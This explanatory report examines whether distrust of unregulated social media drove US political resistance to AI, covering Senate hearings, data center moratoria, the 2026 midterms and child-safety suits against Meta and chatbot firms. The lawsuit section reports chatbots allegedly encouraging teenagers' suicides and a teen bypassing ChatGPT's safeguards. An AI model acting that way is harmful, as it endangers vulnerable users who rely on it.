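# Political resistance to AI: the role of social media, and the effect on the pace of AI development

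## The claim, the terms and the main events, 2016 to 2026

Political resistance to artificial intelligence (AI) is organised or electoral pressure for rules that restrict the building or use of AI. It comes from voters, campaigners, officials and sometimes courts. In the United States it grew from scattered protests in the late 2010s into a theme of the November 2026 midterm elections. That month, 41 ballot measures in ten states involved data centers, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs, according to *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026). Many observers trace this pressure to the country's experience with social media, and some expect the pressure to slow AI development.

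### The causal claim

The full claim is that social media platforms such as Facebook spread through American life with hardly any regulation, and that by the late 2010s voters and lawmakers blamed them for political manipulation, harm to children and the loss of privacy. On this account, when chatbots arrived, some of them from the same companies, the public was already suspicious and politicians did not want to regulate too late again. The platforms also gave opponents of AI an audience and a way to find each other. The last step of the claim is that this hostility led to restrictive rules, which changed how fast AI develops and how much work goes into making it safe.

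In autumn 2024, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, stated the first half of this claim in The Dispatch. He wrote in *Welcome to the Techlash* that a sense of having regulated social media too late "has been driving the politics of AI", a change he regrets. Janet Haven, who runs the research institute Data & Society and wants strict rules, gives much the same history. Her *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures* (2026) compares Congress's failure to pass a privacy law after Facebook's scandals with its failure to legislate on AI after 2023. Agreement between two opponents is some evidence for the claim, but both work on technology policy, so they are likely to explain an election by the history of technology policy even though voters may have had other things in mind.

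The claim has four links, and any of them could fail while the others hold:

1. Social media changed politics, turning opinion against technology companies and leaving lawmakers with a sense of failure.
2. That experience, and the platforms themselves, produce resistance to AI.
3. Resistance becomes rules.
4. Rules change the pace of AI development and the amount of safety work.

Social media could have changed politics in the way the claim requires only if trust in technology companies fell before ChatGPT appeared, which it did. The economist Paul Krugman cites surveys by the Pew Research Center in which 71 percent of Americans said in 2015 that technology companies had a positive effect on the country, and 17 percent a negative one. In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, Krugman writes that this goodwill had gone by 2022. He attributes the fall partly to the harm done by social media and partly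 to technology products getting worse, so the timing fits the claim but doesn't settle the cause. This part of the argument would fail if only journalists and politicians had turned against the industry. The Niskanen Center's *Taming Big Tech* reports critics who believe roughly that, including one who called it a fight between media and tech. Pew's numbers are evidence against their view, although a worse opinion of Google in a survey doesn't show that anyone changed their vote.

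Whether that experience then produced hostility to AI is harder to test, because two mechanisms are involved. The first is memory of that experience. If it matters, people who blame social media for harm should be more hostile to AI than otherwise similar people who don't. *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, from the investor's newsletter Digital Native, mentions studies in which people in countries that favor social media also favor AI, but it names none of them. The same pattern would appear if people in some countries were more pessimistic about new technology in general. Surveys of individuals can provide a better test. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used answers from 1,099 US adults in 2023 to test whether trust in government, trust in AI companies and perceived risk predict support for slowing AI or banning some advanced kinds of it. The analysis controlled for political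 orientation, income, education and exposure to AI, among other things. None of its predictors measures what people think of social media, and a survey that added such a measure would test the link directly.

The other mechanism is social media as a channel for opposition to AI. *Dream machine* (2026) argues that social media rewards outrage and so amplifies a loud anti-AI minority while most people quietly take up the technology. For the claim to hold, posts and videos would also have to change minds, or bring people to council meetings who would otherwise have stayed at home. If Americans who hardly use social media were just as hostile to AI, the channel would matter little.

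Resistance to a technology does not always produce rules, as the history of social media shows. Wake Up To Politics' *Congress Never Regulated Social Media. Here Comes AI* recounts how the Kids Online Safety Act passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in 2024 but never got a vote in the House. Local government can be quicker to act. In Peculiar, Missouri, residents fought a proposed $1.5 billion data center, and in October 2024 the town's Board of Aldermen removed data centers from its list of permitted land uses, which effectively ended the project. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) includes the case in its survey of such disputes. Rules that follow campaigns, in the places where the campaigns were strongest, are evidence that resistance leads to regulation. Bills that fail despite wide support are evidence against it, as are rules whose backers had some other aim.

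The last link has attracted many forecasts. An early essay, *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), suggested that a backlash could "weakly delay AI research" through regulation. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) goes further and predicts that more halts to construction would slow future development. A postponed training run or a late model release would confirm such forecasts if it happened because a refused permit had left the developer short of computers. Counts of stopped projects are weaker evidence. The monitoring group Data Center Watch found that local resistance blocked or delayed 20 projects worth $98 billion between April and June 2025, a figure cited by Tran (2026) in *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics*. But delayed projects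 may still be built, and a developer turned away by one county may build in the next. For safety work, the useful evidence would be budgets, staff numbers and tests carried out before and after a rule took effect. A rule might lead to better testing, or it might move safety researchers onto paperwork.

### Terms

Anti-AI regulation means rules meant to restrict the building or use of AI. (The phrase can be misread as opposition to regulating AI.) The term is imprecise, in part because people disagree about what AI is. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, point out that some laws cover an "AI system", others an "AI-based system" and others "AI technologies", each with a different definition, and that protesters' posters show anything from killer robots to surveillance cameras. Data centers are hard to classify because a town that bans one over noise restricts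 AI without meaning to. The town's motive matters a great deal in judging whether hostility to AI produces rules, but it doesn't change the ban's effect on the supply of computers.

Techlash is the turn of public and political opinion against large technology companies from about 2016, mainly in response to social media. Writers use the word loosely, so a source that mentions a techlash does not always support the claim about social media. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, used it as the title of a 2023 book. According to Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation*, he predicted that rapid invention combined with concentrated wealth would bring public demands for oversight, as in the early twentieth century. His argument is about money and power and does not depend on social media.

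A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train such a model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. This takes compute, the computing capacity needed to train and run AI models. The industry's spending is based on what researchers call the scaling hypothesis, the idea that a model's capability grows with its size. Luccioni and LaCroix explain that a larger model needs more data and more compute to process it. The Rockefeller Institute (2026) notes that after training, answering millions of users also requires huge amounts of computing power, memory and network bandwidth.

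Companies put the specialised chips for this work close together because chips that share a job must constantly exchange results. The resulting AI data centers use far more electricity and land than older ones, Tran writes, and many evaporate large volumes of water to carry off the heat. Data centers of all kinds use 26 percent of the electricity in Virginia, compared with 4 percent nationally. They also need local permits, so a county board can refuse to allow one even though it has no say over how OpenAI trains a model.

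A moratorium is a temporary legal halt. In debates over AI, the word usually refers to a halt on permits for new data centers. The law firm Perkins Coie (2026) describes the typical one as a "study period" of between 45 days and a year, in which planners draft rules on matters such as noise. Politicians also use the word in two other disputes. In September 2026, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, used it for a halt to AI development itself. He rejected the idea because he said the country would lose its edge over China (quoted in NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026). The ten-year moratorium that came before the Senate in 2025 would have stopped states from regulating AI, to the industry's benefit. It was an attempt at preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one.

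The pace of development is how fast the capabilities of frontier models advance. Adoption is how widely people and firms use the models that exist. One measure of adoption, cited by the Rockefeller Institute, comes from researchers associated with the Federal Reserve, who found in August 2024 that 39.4 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI. A rule can affect adoption or development while having little effect on the other. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill described by Wake Up To Politics, would bar companies from offering companion chatbots to minors, which would reduce adoption among teenagers but probably have little effect on the training of the next frontier model. Refusing permission for a data center could slow both. Revenue from users also helps pay for training, so a large enough fall in adoption would eventually slow development. Safety work covers research, testing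 and company practice meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

### Chronology

- 2016: The US presidential election starts a long argument over false stories and foreign propaganda on social media, and the techlash begins.
- March 2018: News breaks that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, harvested the personal data of up to 87 million Facebook users, and Congress summons Mark Zuckerberg, a sequence Haven treats as the model for later inaction.
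- June 2018: Google announces that it will not renew a military AI contract after more than 4,000 employees sign a petition, one of the earlier cases in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, publishes an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models.
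- May 2023: Senator Richard Blumenthal opens a hearing on AI by saying that Congress "failed to meet the moment on social media", in the words of the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).
- July 2025: The Senate removes the ban on state AI rules from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1, as announced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.
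- August 2026: More than 100 local governments have banned or restricted data centers and New York has imposed the first statewide moratorium, by the count in McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026).
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both houses of Congress after a campaign in which many candidates attacked data centers.

Distrust of the platforms came before ChatGPT, which fits the claim. But the large wave of restrictions came eight years after the Cambridge Analytica scandal and more than three years after ChatGPT, which is late for a reaction to social media alone.

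### Rival explanations

Electricity prices explain the delay better. The independent monitor of PJM, the grid that serves much of the Mid-Atlantic, attributed 70 percent of one year's price increases, or $9.3 billion, to demand from data centers. Tran, who reports the figure, adds that some analysts blame PJM's repeated errors in forecasting demand. In 2025, Democrats who campaigned largely on utility costs won two seats on Georgia's utility commission by more than 25 points. If bills are the main cause, resistance should be strongest where bills have risen most, regardless of what people there think of Facebook, and it should ease when companies pay for their own power.

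Fear for jobs is another possible cause of the resistance, and AI companies have added to it. Krugman recalls that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment as high as 20 percent within one to five years. Blumenthal had called mass job losses perhaps "the biggest nightmare" in the same speech in which he expressed regret about social media, so the speech is evidence for both causes.

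Dislike of billionaires is hard to separate from the techlash, because some of the same men own social media platforms and build AI. A voter who resents Zuckerberg's wealth might give a pollster the same answer as one who resents what Instagram did to her daughter. Brookings connects the hostility to income inequality, the low taxes that technology firms pay and their owners' closeness to political leaders. In Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant, said the election was about "costs and corruption", as voters saw data center builders collect tax breaks while their own electric bills went up.

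AI's own risks could have produced resistance even without social media. NPR reported that some members of Congress felt new urgency in September 2026 after a series of grim warnings from the industry's leaders. Lawmakers also don't always compare AI to Facebook. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, who wants a pause, compared it to nuclear power, and her proposed oversight committee is modeled on the one Congress set up for atomic energy in 1946, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

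These causes can all operate at once, and Krugman thinks they reinforce each other. The social media claim should therefore be tested by asking how much resistance would remain without that history. The midterms are a poor guide to the answer. Garofalo (2026) notes in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* that high prices, the war in Iran and the usual swing against the president's party all pointed to a Democratic win. Data centers were also not among the top issues for most voters, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026).

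## How the failure to regulate social media shaped lawmakers' approach to AI

Members of Congress often justify AI regulation by pointing to their own record on social media. They argue that by the time they regretted passing almost no laws, the platforms were too big to change easily, so AI needs rules before it reaches the same point.

### Cambridge Analytica and its aftermath

Political manipulation was the first harm to hold Congress's attention. The Cambridge Analytica scandal gave critics of the platforms an easy case to explain. The consultancy, which had worked for Donald Trump's campaign, got its data from a researcher whose personality quiz collected information about the people who took it and their friends.

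Lawmakers were more certain that social media had caused harm than about what the harm was. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware said at the May 2023 hearing on AI that the platforms had caused serious harms "that we don't fully understand". A few minutes later he spoke of their "demonstrably harmful impacts" on recent elections.

According to the technology journalist Casey Newton, in *The AI backlash needs a plan* (2026), Congress spent about four years from 2018 being "performatively furious" at the companies. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave it tens of thousands of pages of internal documents. Antitrust subcommittees produced a 450-page report and a package of bills. Newton counts only one resulting law, a TikTok ban that nobody enforced, and says courts and state attorneys general eventually punished the platforms. His count omits the Take It Down Act, which Congress passed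 in 2025 and which makes platforms remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones. But the United States still has no comprehensive privacy law, and Section 230 remains in force.

Section 230, part of a 1996 law, comes up often in arguments about AI. Under it, a website is not legally the publisher of what its users post. *Lawmakers "Move Fast and Break Things" when Regulating Social Media*, from the free-market think tank R Street, explains why Congress wanted it. A court had held the online service Prodigy liable for a user's post about a brokerage firm because Prodigy tried to moderate its message boards. A service that moderated nothing would not have been liable. Section 230 removed this penalty for moderating, but it also made platforms very hard to sue, which many members of Congress came to regret.

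### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Governments can easily change the course of a new technology, but they don't yet know what effects it will have. By the time they know, people depend on the technology and companies have invested heavily in it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

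Social media would have been easier to regulate before its dangers were clear. MySpace reached 1 million monthly users in 2004 and Facebook reached 1 billion in 2012, according to *Will AI Regulation "Avoid Past Mistakes" or Just Make Different Ones?*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that opposes regulating AI early. In 2004 Congress could have limited the data such sites collected without upsetting many voters or investors, but hardly anyone was predicting a scandal like Cambridge Analytica. By 2018 the danger was obvious, but an enormous advertising business depended on the data.

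Lawmakers who want to avoid "the same mistake" worry about the second half of the dilemma, in which a technology becomes entrenched. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified in May 2023, said of social media that "many unfortunate decisions got locked in". Senator Richard Blumenthal warned in September 2023 that AI would be harder to contain than social media "if we let this horse get out of the barn" (*Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*).

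A legislature that regulates a technology early has to guess what its effects will be, which is the first half of the dilemma. Collingridge recommended technologies and policies that are easy to correct if they turn out to be mistakes, rather than simply earlier regulation. For AI, that might mean choosing a rule that expires after a few years, or an agency that can revise its own standards, over a detailed statute.

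### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

Blumenthal began the May 2023 hearing by playing a recording of a software clone of his voice reading words that ChatGPT had written. Over the next three hours, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, at least six senators described the handling of social media as a mistake or a failure. Five were Democrats (Blumenthal, Coons, Dick Durbin, Cory Booker and Alex Padilla) and one, Lindsey Graham, was a Republican.

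The senators had different mistakes in mind. Durbin blamed the decision to give a young industry "breathing space" by shielding it from lawsuits. He said he wasn't sure he was happy with the outcome, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied, "Me, either." Graham described a mother who complains to a company three times that other users are bullying her child, gets no answer, and cannot sue after the child's suicide. Padilla's narrower concern was that platforms had spent too little on moderating content in languages other than English, and that AI companies would neglect the same users.

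Altman agreed that AI needed regulation but disputed the comparison. "This is not social media," he told Senator Amy Klobuchar. He argued that a person using ChatGPT works alone with a tool and can check or change what it produces before anyone else sees it. He accepted that the results could then spread through social media.

The comparison gave senators a reason to act soon, but most of their ideas about what to do came from elsewhere. Graham wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licenses, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Marcus wanted safety reviews before release, like those of the Food and Drug Administration, and Senator Peter Welch cited the commissions that Congress had created for railroads and Wall Street. The senators drew most clearly on social media when they discussed liability. Graham and Durbin both pressed Altman on Section 230, and he said OpenAI was not claiming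 its protection. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, later proposed a bill to deny that protection in cases involving generative AI. R Street criticizes the bill as badly drafted.

Regret over social media did not make these senators want to stop AI. Hawley asked the witnesses whether a six-month pause would help, but Blumenthal said he would be very worried about "a flat stop sign" while adversaries moved ahead, and Booker said "nobody's pausing". The rules they favored could still have slowed development, since a developer waiting for a license cannot release its model. But that would have been a side effect, so the senators' positions do not fully support the claim that regret over social media led lawmakers to slow AI deliberately.

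The May hearing was the first of six that the subcommittee held on AI in 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Rachel Leach, 2026) analyzed all six, which included 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, then coded passages of one to six lines for ideas about AI that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up. Three ideas stood out: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it to protect American values.

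The comparison with social media is not among the three ideas. This is only weak evidence that it was unimportant, because Leach was looking for ideas that passed from the industry to the senators, and the senators had brought this one themselves. She also doesn't report how often each idea came up. Her figures for the witnesses are a little confusing. She writes that ten of sixteen participants represented the industry, but her appendix lists all 21 witnesses and classes eight of them purely as technology industry, with five more who had current or past ties to it.

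Leach argues that treating AI as unstoppable spares legislators the hard work of deciding whether to limit it. At the second hearing, Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared AI to a gold rush. Leach's argument helps to explain how senators could believe they had acted too late on social media, yet make such modest demands and leave the pace of AI to the companies.

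In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework that combined licensing, an independent oversight body, legal liability, and access to data for researchers. Blumenthal hoped to turn it into legislation by the end of that year, but Congress did not pass it.

### The case for the analogy and the case against

*Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, makes the fullest argument for treating social media and AI alike. It identifies five features of social media that did harm and that AI shares. Both industries can make money from advertising, which rewards surveillance because a company that knows more about its users can charge advertisers more to reach them. Both spread content virally, and AI can also produce it (researchers at Indiana University found more than 1,100 Twitter accounts that seemed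 to run on ChatGPT). The other two features are lock-in, which makes it hard for users to leave, and monopoly.

Schneier and Sanders think chatbots could be worse than social media in some of these respects. Most people can recognize an advertisement in search results, but if a chatbot recommends a toaster, its user can't easily tell whether the manufacturer paid for the recommendation. Altman told the 2023 hearing that OpenAI did not depend on advertising, but when Booker asked whether it ever would, he said he "wouldn't say never". Schneier and Sanders want stronger antitrust enforcement, limits on advertising, rules that let users take their data elsewhere, and AI tools built by government. They believe "it's not too late" for these measures.

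ITIF replies that nobody knows whether early regulation would have made social media better. Some people wanted platforms to remove more content and others wanted less removed, so a law passed in 2005 would have satisfied at most one side. Even on privacy, where most of Congress says it wants a law, members have spent years arguing over whether individuals could sue under it and whether it would override state laws. ITIF adds that rules can backfire, citing a law against online sex trafficking that put sex workers in danger.

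R Street argues that Congress was careless with social media rather than passive, producing dozens of bills, many of which would have done damage. Sponsors of one bill expected it to produce both more and less moderation. In Minnesota, a 2022 proposal to keep algorithms from targeting content at children was so vague that it would have covered every algorithm, including one that shows the newest posts first. R Street found early AI bills milder, and notes that existing law covers some AI, such as software in medical devices.

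These objections are good reasons to doubt that Congress simply had the right law available and didn't pass it, but they are less convincing as reasons to wait. Disagreement about what platforms should remove does not explain why Congress left the collection of personal data almost unregulated, and ITIF itself says Congress should have passed a privacy law years ago.

The strength of the analogy between social media and AI depends on which part of AI a rule would cover. *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) compares the two technologies on 21 features and finds that they share 12, including personalization and decisions that outsiders cannot inspect. It concludes that most of the differences are matters of degree. But the paper is about content moderation, where the resemblance is strongest. The resemblance is also strong for advertising, privacy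 and products that children use.

The comparison between social media and AI is weaker on lock-in. People stay on Facebook because their friends are there, but someone who dislikes a chatbot can switch without persuading anyone else to. The law also differs, because Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what other people write, and a chatbot generates its own text. Marcus drew this distinction at the hearing, though he also said that nobody knew for certain how the courts would rule.

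Social media offers little guidance on the most serious risks of frontier models. As Newton observes, Instagram was never going to automate anyone's job or invent a biological weapon. A regulator worried about such weapons would learn more from the control of dangerous pathogens. It would also have far fewer companies to watch than a social media regulator dealing with billions of posts. Altman expected that few developers could afford to build the most capable models, and he suggested requiring licenses above a certain amount of compute.

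### China and the European Union

China and the European Union both moved to regulate AI before the United States did, and both already regulated platforms. This suggests that regret over unregulated platforms was not the main source of AI rules. If it had been, the countries that had left platforms alone should have acted first.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, built its AI rules on its rules for social media. Its regulation on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what users see next, took effect in March 2022. It required companies to let users switch off personalized recommendations and to register any algorithm capable of swaying public opinion. The regulator completed rules on deepfakes in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and required providers of influential chatbots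 to use the same registry. The AI rules extended the government's control of information to a new source, using staff and procedures already in place. They were not an attempt to make up for a failure to regulate social media, because the government had never taken a hands-off approach to online speech.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT. The proposal drew largely on product safety law, with stricter duties for riskier uses. It would have banned a few practices, such as government scoring of citizens, and set detailed requirements for software that screens job applicants. A chatbot would mainly have had to tell people they were talking to a machine. By then, Europe's privacy law had applied since 2018, and the Commission had proposed new rules for platforms in December 2020. Blumenthal conceded at the 2023 hearing that "on social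 media, Europe is ahead of us".

The European case also illustrates the first half of Collingridge's dilemma. The 2021 draft of the law was organized around particular uses of AI and had no category for general-purpose models, which can be put to many different uses. Acting early gave Europe a bill to amend when these models became the main subject after ChatGPT appeared, but the European Parliament and national governments still had to agree on a separate set of duties for them. They added those duties before adopting the law in 2024.

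These two cases suggest that a government is better prepared to regulate AI if it has already regulated platforms than if it only regrets not having done so. But two cases are too few to be sure, especially since China's regulator does not need the consent of an elected opposition.

### The argument after the 2026 elections

Democrats' victory in November 2026 revived the "same mistake" argument, and its supporters could now cite the failure to regulate AI as well as social media. Janet Haven recalls that Senate leaders responded to ChatGPT with the AI Insight Forums of 2023, a series of meetings with company heads, researchers and advocates. At one on catastrophic risk, she argued that Congress should regulate AI's existing harms to build the ability to deal with larger ones. The forums led to a 2024 "roadmap" that advised committees to consider various concerns. Haven blames this outcome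 on the industry's money and access, and on its warnings that regulation would hurt the economy and national security.

Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, puts more of the blame on the reformers. He says nobody agreed on what "safe" social media meant, and hearings on one problem strayed into all the others. He sees the same confusion in the debate over AI. ITIF's first objection is similar, although ITIF wants Congress to hold back and Newton wants it to regulate. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarizes two other mistakes he warns about. The first is that Democrats have no fallback if a filibuster or a presidential veto stops their bills. The second is that the people who want action, including more than 800 local groups fighting data centers and the parents of children harmed by chatbots, rarely talk to one another.

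Some of the current proposals are older than the AI debate. In *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI*, Marwick (2026) interprets the election partly as a vote against the power of technology companies. She wants Congress to use it to pass a comprehensive privacy law, strengthen regulators and give researchers access to company data. Klobuchar was already promoting a bill on researchers' access to social media data at the 2023 hearing.

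Lawmakers' regret over social media has so far led to little federal law on either technology. The Senate refused to block state AI laws in 2025, but that created no national rule. Newton's explanation, a lack of agreed goals, accounts for some of this, but not for the House's failure to take up the Kids Online Safety Act, which nearly every senator had supported. Haven's emphasis on lobbying fits that case better, though House members also had their own objections, including fears about censorship.

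Newton cites a prediction by Shakeel Hashim, of the AI newsletter Transformer, that the next Congress will pass a bill regulating frontier models in the first months of 2027, perhaps with Trump's signature. If it does, it will be hard to tell how much social media contributed, because the bill's supporters would also be responding to voters angry about data centers and to AI companies that have asked for rules.

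## Child-safety campaigns and lawsuits, from platforms to chatbots

Congress left the harms of social media largely to the courts, and in 2026 juries began to find against the platforms. Many of the campaigners and lawyers behind those cases have since targeted AI companies. This overlap in people is the most direct connection between hostility to social media and hostility to AI.

### The coalition

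Bereaved parents give the campaign much of its force. Amy Neville and Kristin Bride, who lost sons on the same day in 2020, organize an annual Social Media Victims Remembrance Day, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *Meta Wants to Co-Opt KOSA to Get Out of Court* (2026). The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against both social media companies and the AI industry's political spending. In June 2026 it joined Parents Rise, Design It For Us and dozens of other groups in urging a House committee to drop a children's safety bill they thought too weak.

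Eight state attorneys general led the investigation behind the states' 2023 lawsuit against Meta, according to Ortutay's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). By November 2026, four of those eight states (California, Florida, Kentucky and Nebraska) had also sued AI companies. New Jersey, another of the eight, had sued Meta under Attorney General Matthew Platkin, who then left office and started a law firm. In April 2026, he sued OpenAI on behalf of a user who blamed ChatGPT for severe mental health problems, as Redmond (2026) reports in *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*.

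Trial lawyers also moved from platforms to chatbots. Matthew Bergman founded the Social Media Victims Law Center to sue platforms, and his firm later represented families suing chatbot companies. In June 2026, the American Association for Justice, the trial lawyers' lobby, objected to language that Meta reportedly wanted in a children's safety bill. Julia Duncan, the association's representative, said the language would give immunity to "any AI or social media company".

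The coalition crosses party lines. *History Doesn't Repeat, But It Often Rhymes*, by the conservative Christian group Concerned Women for America, lists eight ways chatbots resemble social media, including compulsive use and inappropriate conversations with minors. On the left, Project 2029, which is writing an agenda for the next Democratic presidential nominee, chose online child safety as its first subject. Semafor reports that its backers include Jonathan Haidt, the psychologist who wrote *The Anxious Generation*, and Randi Weingarten, the head of a national teachers' union.

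But some of the most effective campaigners were not involved in the fight over social media. Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine, who each blame a chatbot for a son's death, testified to the Senate in September 2025. They would have had a grievance against AI companies even without social media.

### Getting round Section 230

Section 230 shields a website from liability only for information that comes from "another information content provider", which the law defines as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating the information. A parent whose daughter saw posts encouraging self-harm could therefore sue whoever wrote them, but had little hope of suing the platform.

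Lawyers got round this by suing over the design of the product. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, an early success, the parents of boys who died in a high-speed crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, arguing that it encouraged teenagers to drive too fast. A federal appeals court let the case proceed in 2021 because Snap had built the filter and the parents' claim didn't depend on anything a user had posted.

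States also got around Section 230 by suing platforms over what they told the public. The law doesn't cover a company's own statements, so it doesn't protect a company that calls its product safe while knowing otherwise.

### The 2026 findings against Meta

Both approaches won in the same week. On 24 March 2026, a state jury in Santa Fe, New Mexico, found that Meta knew it was damaging children's mental health and hid what it had learned about the sexual exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram. The jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties under the state's Unfair Practices Act. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly for treating young people, according to Newsday's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

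The next day, a jury in Los Angeles County Superior Court found Meta and YouTube negligent. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) quotes a campaigner who said the two verdicts ended the industry's "free rein to addict and harm children". The Los Angeles plaintiff, a woman aged 20, said her addiction to social media had begun in childhood. The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026), her lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay and the endless feed, while the companies repeatedly objected that the questions strayed into content. Design and content are hard to separate, because an endless feed keeps a child watching only if the videos hold the child's attention. Meta appealed in July, and a higher court could still reject the distinction between design and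 content.

The Los Angeles award was tiny for Meta, but thousands of similar suits were pending. On 26 August, a week into a federal trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to pay 47 states up to $17.1 billion, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). It also agreed to limit children's daily time on Instagram and Facebook, stop notifications during school hours and strengthen its age checks. In October, Meta was ordered to pay $25 billion after a New Mexico jury found that it had misled consumers about privacy, according to Global News' *Meta ordered to pay US$25B* (2026).

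### Lawsuits over chatbots

In October 2024, Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. Bergman's firm helped represent her. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after a sexually explicit relationship with a bot that urged him to "come home to me as soon as possible", according to Wake Up To Politics. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the bot's words. In May 2025, a federal judge declined to accept that argument at that early stage and allowed claims that the app was a defective product to proceed. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the case.

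In August 2025, Raine and his wife sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT advised him on how to take his life. OpenAI denies responsibility and says he bypassed its safeguards.

Section 230 is probably a weaker defense for a chatbot company than for a platform, because a chatbot composes its own replies. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this during a Supreme Court argument in 2023, but his remark was not a ruling. A company could answer that its model builds replies out of other people's writing and the user's own prompt. Project 2029 wants Congress to settle the question by stating that Section 230 doesn't cover AI-generated content. Even without that defense, a company could still invoke the First Amendment or argue that the user was in crisis long before opening the app.

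Kentucky brought the first state case against a chatbot company when it sued Character.AI early in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and its suit also named Sam Altman personally. Florida accuses the company of failing to warn users about self-harm, violence and addiction, and of collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The private firm Keller Postman represents Florida alongside the state's own lawyers, according to Top Class Actions (2026).

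On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts under consumer protection law, which New Mexico had used against Meta. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) calls the New Mexico case their "template" and predicts that the outcome will depend on whether OpenAI told the truth about its product. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. Another 42 states, led by New York, are investigating the company.

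States moved much faster against chatbots than against social media. Instagram was 13 years old when the states sued Meta in 2023, whereas Florida sued OpenAI three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. Experience with the platforms probably explains part of the difference, because the states already had a legal theory and lawyers who knew how to use it. Evidence is also easier to collect against chatbots, since a grieving parent can print out what ChatGPT told a child but has no comparable record of how years of scrolling affected them.

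### State laws and federal bills

California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. New York's requires companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind them regularly that they are talking to a machine. California's imposes similar duties, and also requires companies to remind minors every three hours to take a break, forbids showing them sexually explicit images and lets injured users sue. Governor Gavin Newsom signed this law but vetoed a stricter one, which he feared would keep minors from using chatbots at all.

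A similar dispute surrounds the GUARD Act in Congress. The bill would ban companion bots for minors, make companies verify every user's age, and require a reminder every 30 minutes that the chatbot isn't human. It would also allow fines of $100,000 for chatbots that encourage suicide or draw minors into sexual conversations. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 in spring 2026. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom told Wake Up To Politics that the bill's definition of a companion covers all the popular chatbots, so a teenager could not ask ChatGPT for help with homework. Stefan Turkheimer of RAINN, which runs a sexual assault hotline, replied that the conversations in the Raine case had begun with homework.

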